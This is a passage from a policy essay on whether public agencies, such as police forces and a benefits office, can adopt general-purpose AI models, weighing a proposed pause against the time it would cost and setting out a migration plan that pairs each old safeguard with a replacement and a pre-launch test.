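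### Whether to use a general-purpose model at all

Relins and Birks recommend that agencies first ask whether a specialized tool could do the job. If an agency has the data, methods and expertise to build one, they think it should. If it doesn't, it should record why, so that it adopts a general-purpose model out of necessity rather than convenience.

This is good advice for choosing which applications to investigate. Amsterdam's scoring tool failed, but the city could detect the failure. The advice helps less with medical letters, because a scoring tool can't summarize them and the realistic alternative is for a caseworker to read them unaided.

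Relins and Birks would treat a whole system as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs any step in it, even copying details from a form into a conventional scoring tool. They are right that errors in an early step affect everything after it. But the office can check a copied date against the form, so it can count those errors as easily as it counted the old tool's. Treating that step like a written judgement of someone's honesty would waste scarce testing time.

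Relins and Birks's boldest proposal is to pause the operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them on particular police tasks and gathered enough evidence of how the models behave. An independent body with power over police forces and suppliers would decide when those conditions were met, and would require new evaluations when models changed. Relins and Birks acknowledge that no country has such a body.

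The best argument for a pause is that an agency finds it hard to act on bad results once staff depend on a tool and ministers have promised savings from it. HHS's reluctance to give up Claude suggests that such dependence can develop within months. Relins and Birks also doubt that agencies can confine their caution to high-stakes uses, since a routine incident summary becomes high-stakes when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is safe. A wrapper's menu of permitted tasks doesn't solve that problem, because it controls what staff ask for but not how colleagues later use the answer.

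Delay also has drawbacks. At the rate the Home Office measured, asylum summaries would save about 3,800 hours over 10,000 cases, and without that time, people wait longer for decisions. A ban can also push staff towards tools that leave no record. Relins and Birks call their condition for ending the pause concrete, but they specify no error rate or number of cases, so an opponent of the technology could always ask for more evidence.

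Their argument also contains a tension, because they hold that each deployment has to generate its own evidence under operational conditions but would forbid operational use until that evidence exists. An agency can largely avoid this problem through parallel running and planted errors, since neither exposes applicants to the model's mistakes.

A pause is most justified where nobody can correct a mistake before it does harm, or where the record should contain one person's own perceptions, such as a police officer's account of using force. A benefits office that can check a summary against the file and reverse a wrong refusal before the applicant loses income could reasonably use a wrapper instead of waiting, but only if it has been tested. Most of a wrapper's advantages depend on features that somebody has to switch on.

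### A migration plan for the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office has considered keeping its scoring tool. It concludes that the tool misses too much, because the useful information is now in letters and statements that applicants upload. The office records that reasoning and decides to have a general-purpose model read each application and draft a recommendation on whether to investigate. Before the launch, it lists what protected applicants under the old tool and gives each protection a replacement and a test:

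| Old safeguard | Replacement | Test before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry for the scoring tool | An entry for this use of the model, linked to the old entry | Someone outside the office works out from the register which software handled applications in a given month |
| A fixed list of inputs | The wrapper sends only approved documents and removes banned fields | Staff try to submit other files and tasks, and the wrapper blocks and logs every attempt |
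| A known error rate | A set of 1,140 past applications with agreed answers | Reviewers compare the model's errors with the old tool's on the same cases |
| Error rates for each group | The same comparison, with extra cases from small groups | Staff change only the applicant's nationality or sex, run each version repeatedly and compare the recommendations |
| Readable weights | A page reference for every fact in the recommendation | A second caseworker finds each fact in the file, then removes an important one to see whether the recommendation changes |
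| A log and exact replay | A full record of each request and answer, kept until appeals are over | An employee who had no part in 20 decisions reconstructs them from the log alone |
| Separate officials to screen, investigate and decide | The same division, with drafts hidden until the screener enters a provisional view | Staff try to release a case without approval, and reviewers look for errors planted in old cases |
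| The option of switching the tool off | A written manual procedure and staff who still know it | The office works without the model for a day |

The register and the log can match the old safeguards fairly closely. The page references can't fully replace readable weights, because they show that a fact is true but not how much it counted. The office should tell applicants which facts it relied on and let them ask for a fresh decision by someone who hasn't seen the model's recommendation.

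A failed test is useful only if someone has to act on it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies that an organizational chart doesn't prove oversight. Better evidence includes a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, a way to escalate the problem, and a record of what happened. The benefits office could name one manager who must suspend the model if, for example, monthly checks find serious errors in more than 4% of cases.

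The office should run the two systems in parallel before the launch. When it turns off the old tool, it should keep a working copy and the logs until no applicant the tool scored can still appeal.

The tests take about 300 hours, a small fraction of the time a large office could save by using the model. Marking 1,140 answers takes 190 hours. Reviewers need about 100 more to check 400 old drafts, 100 of them with a planted error, at 15 minutes each. If they catch 60 of the 100 errors, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness. Reconstructing 20 decisions at half an hour each adds 10 hours. If the model saves 45 minutes per case after proper checking, an office with 10,000 cases a year saves 7,500 hours, and the tests take up 4% of that.

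An office with 500 cases would save only 375 hours and spend 80% of them on the same tests. If an update forced it to repeat some of that work, it would save even less. It would do better to share a wrapper and a test set with other small offices that apply the same benefit rules, or to keep the tool it has.
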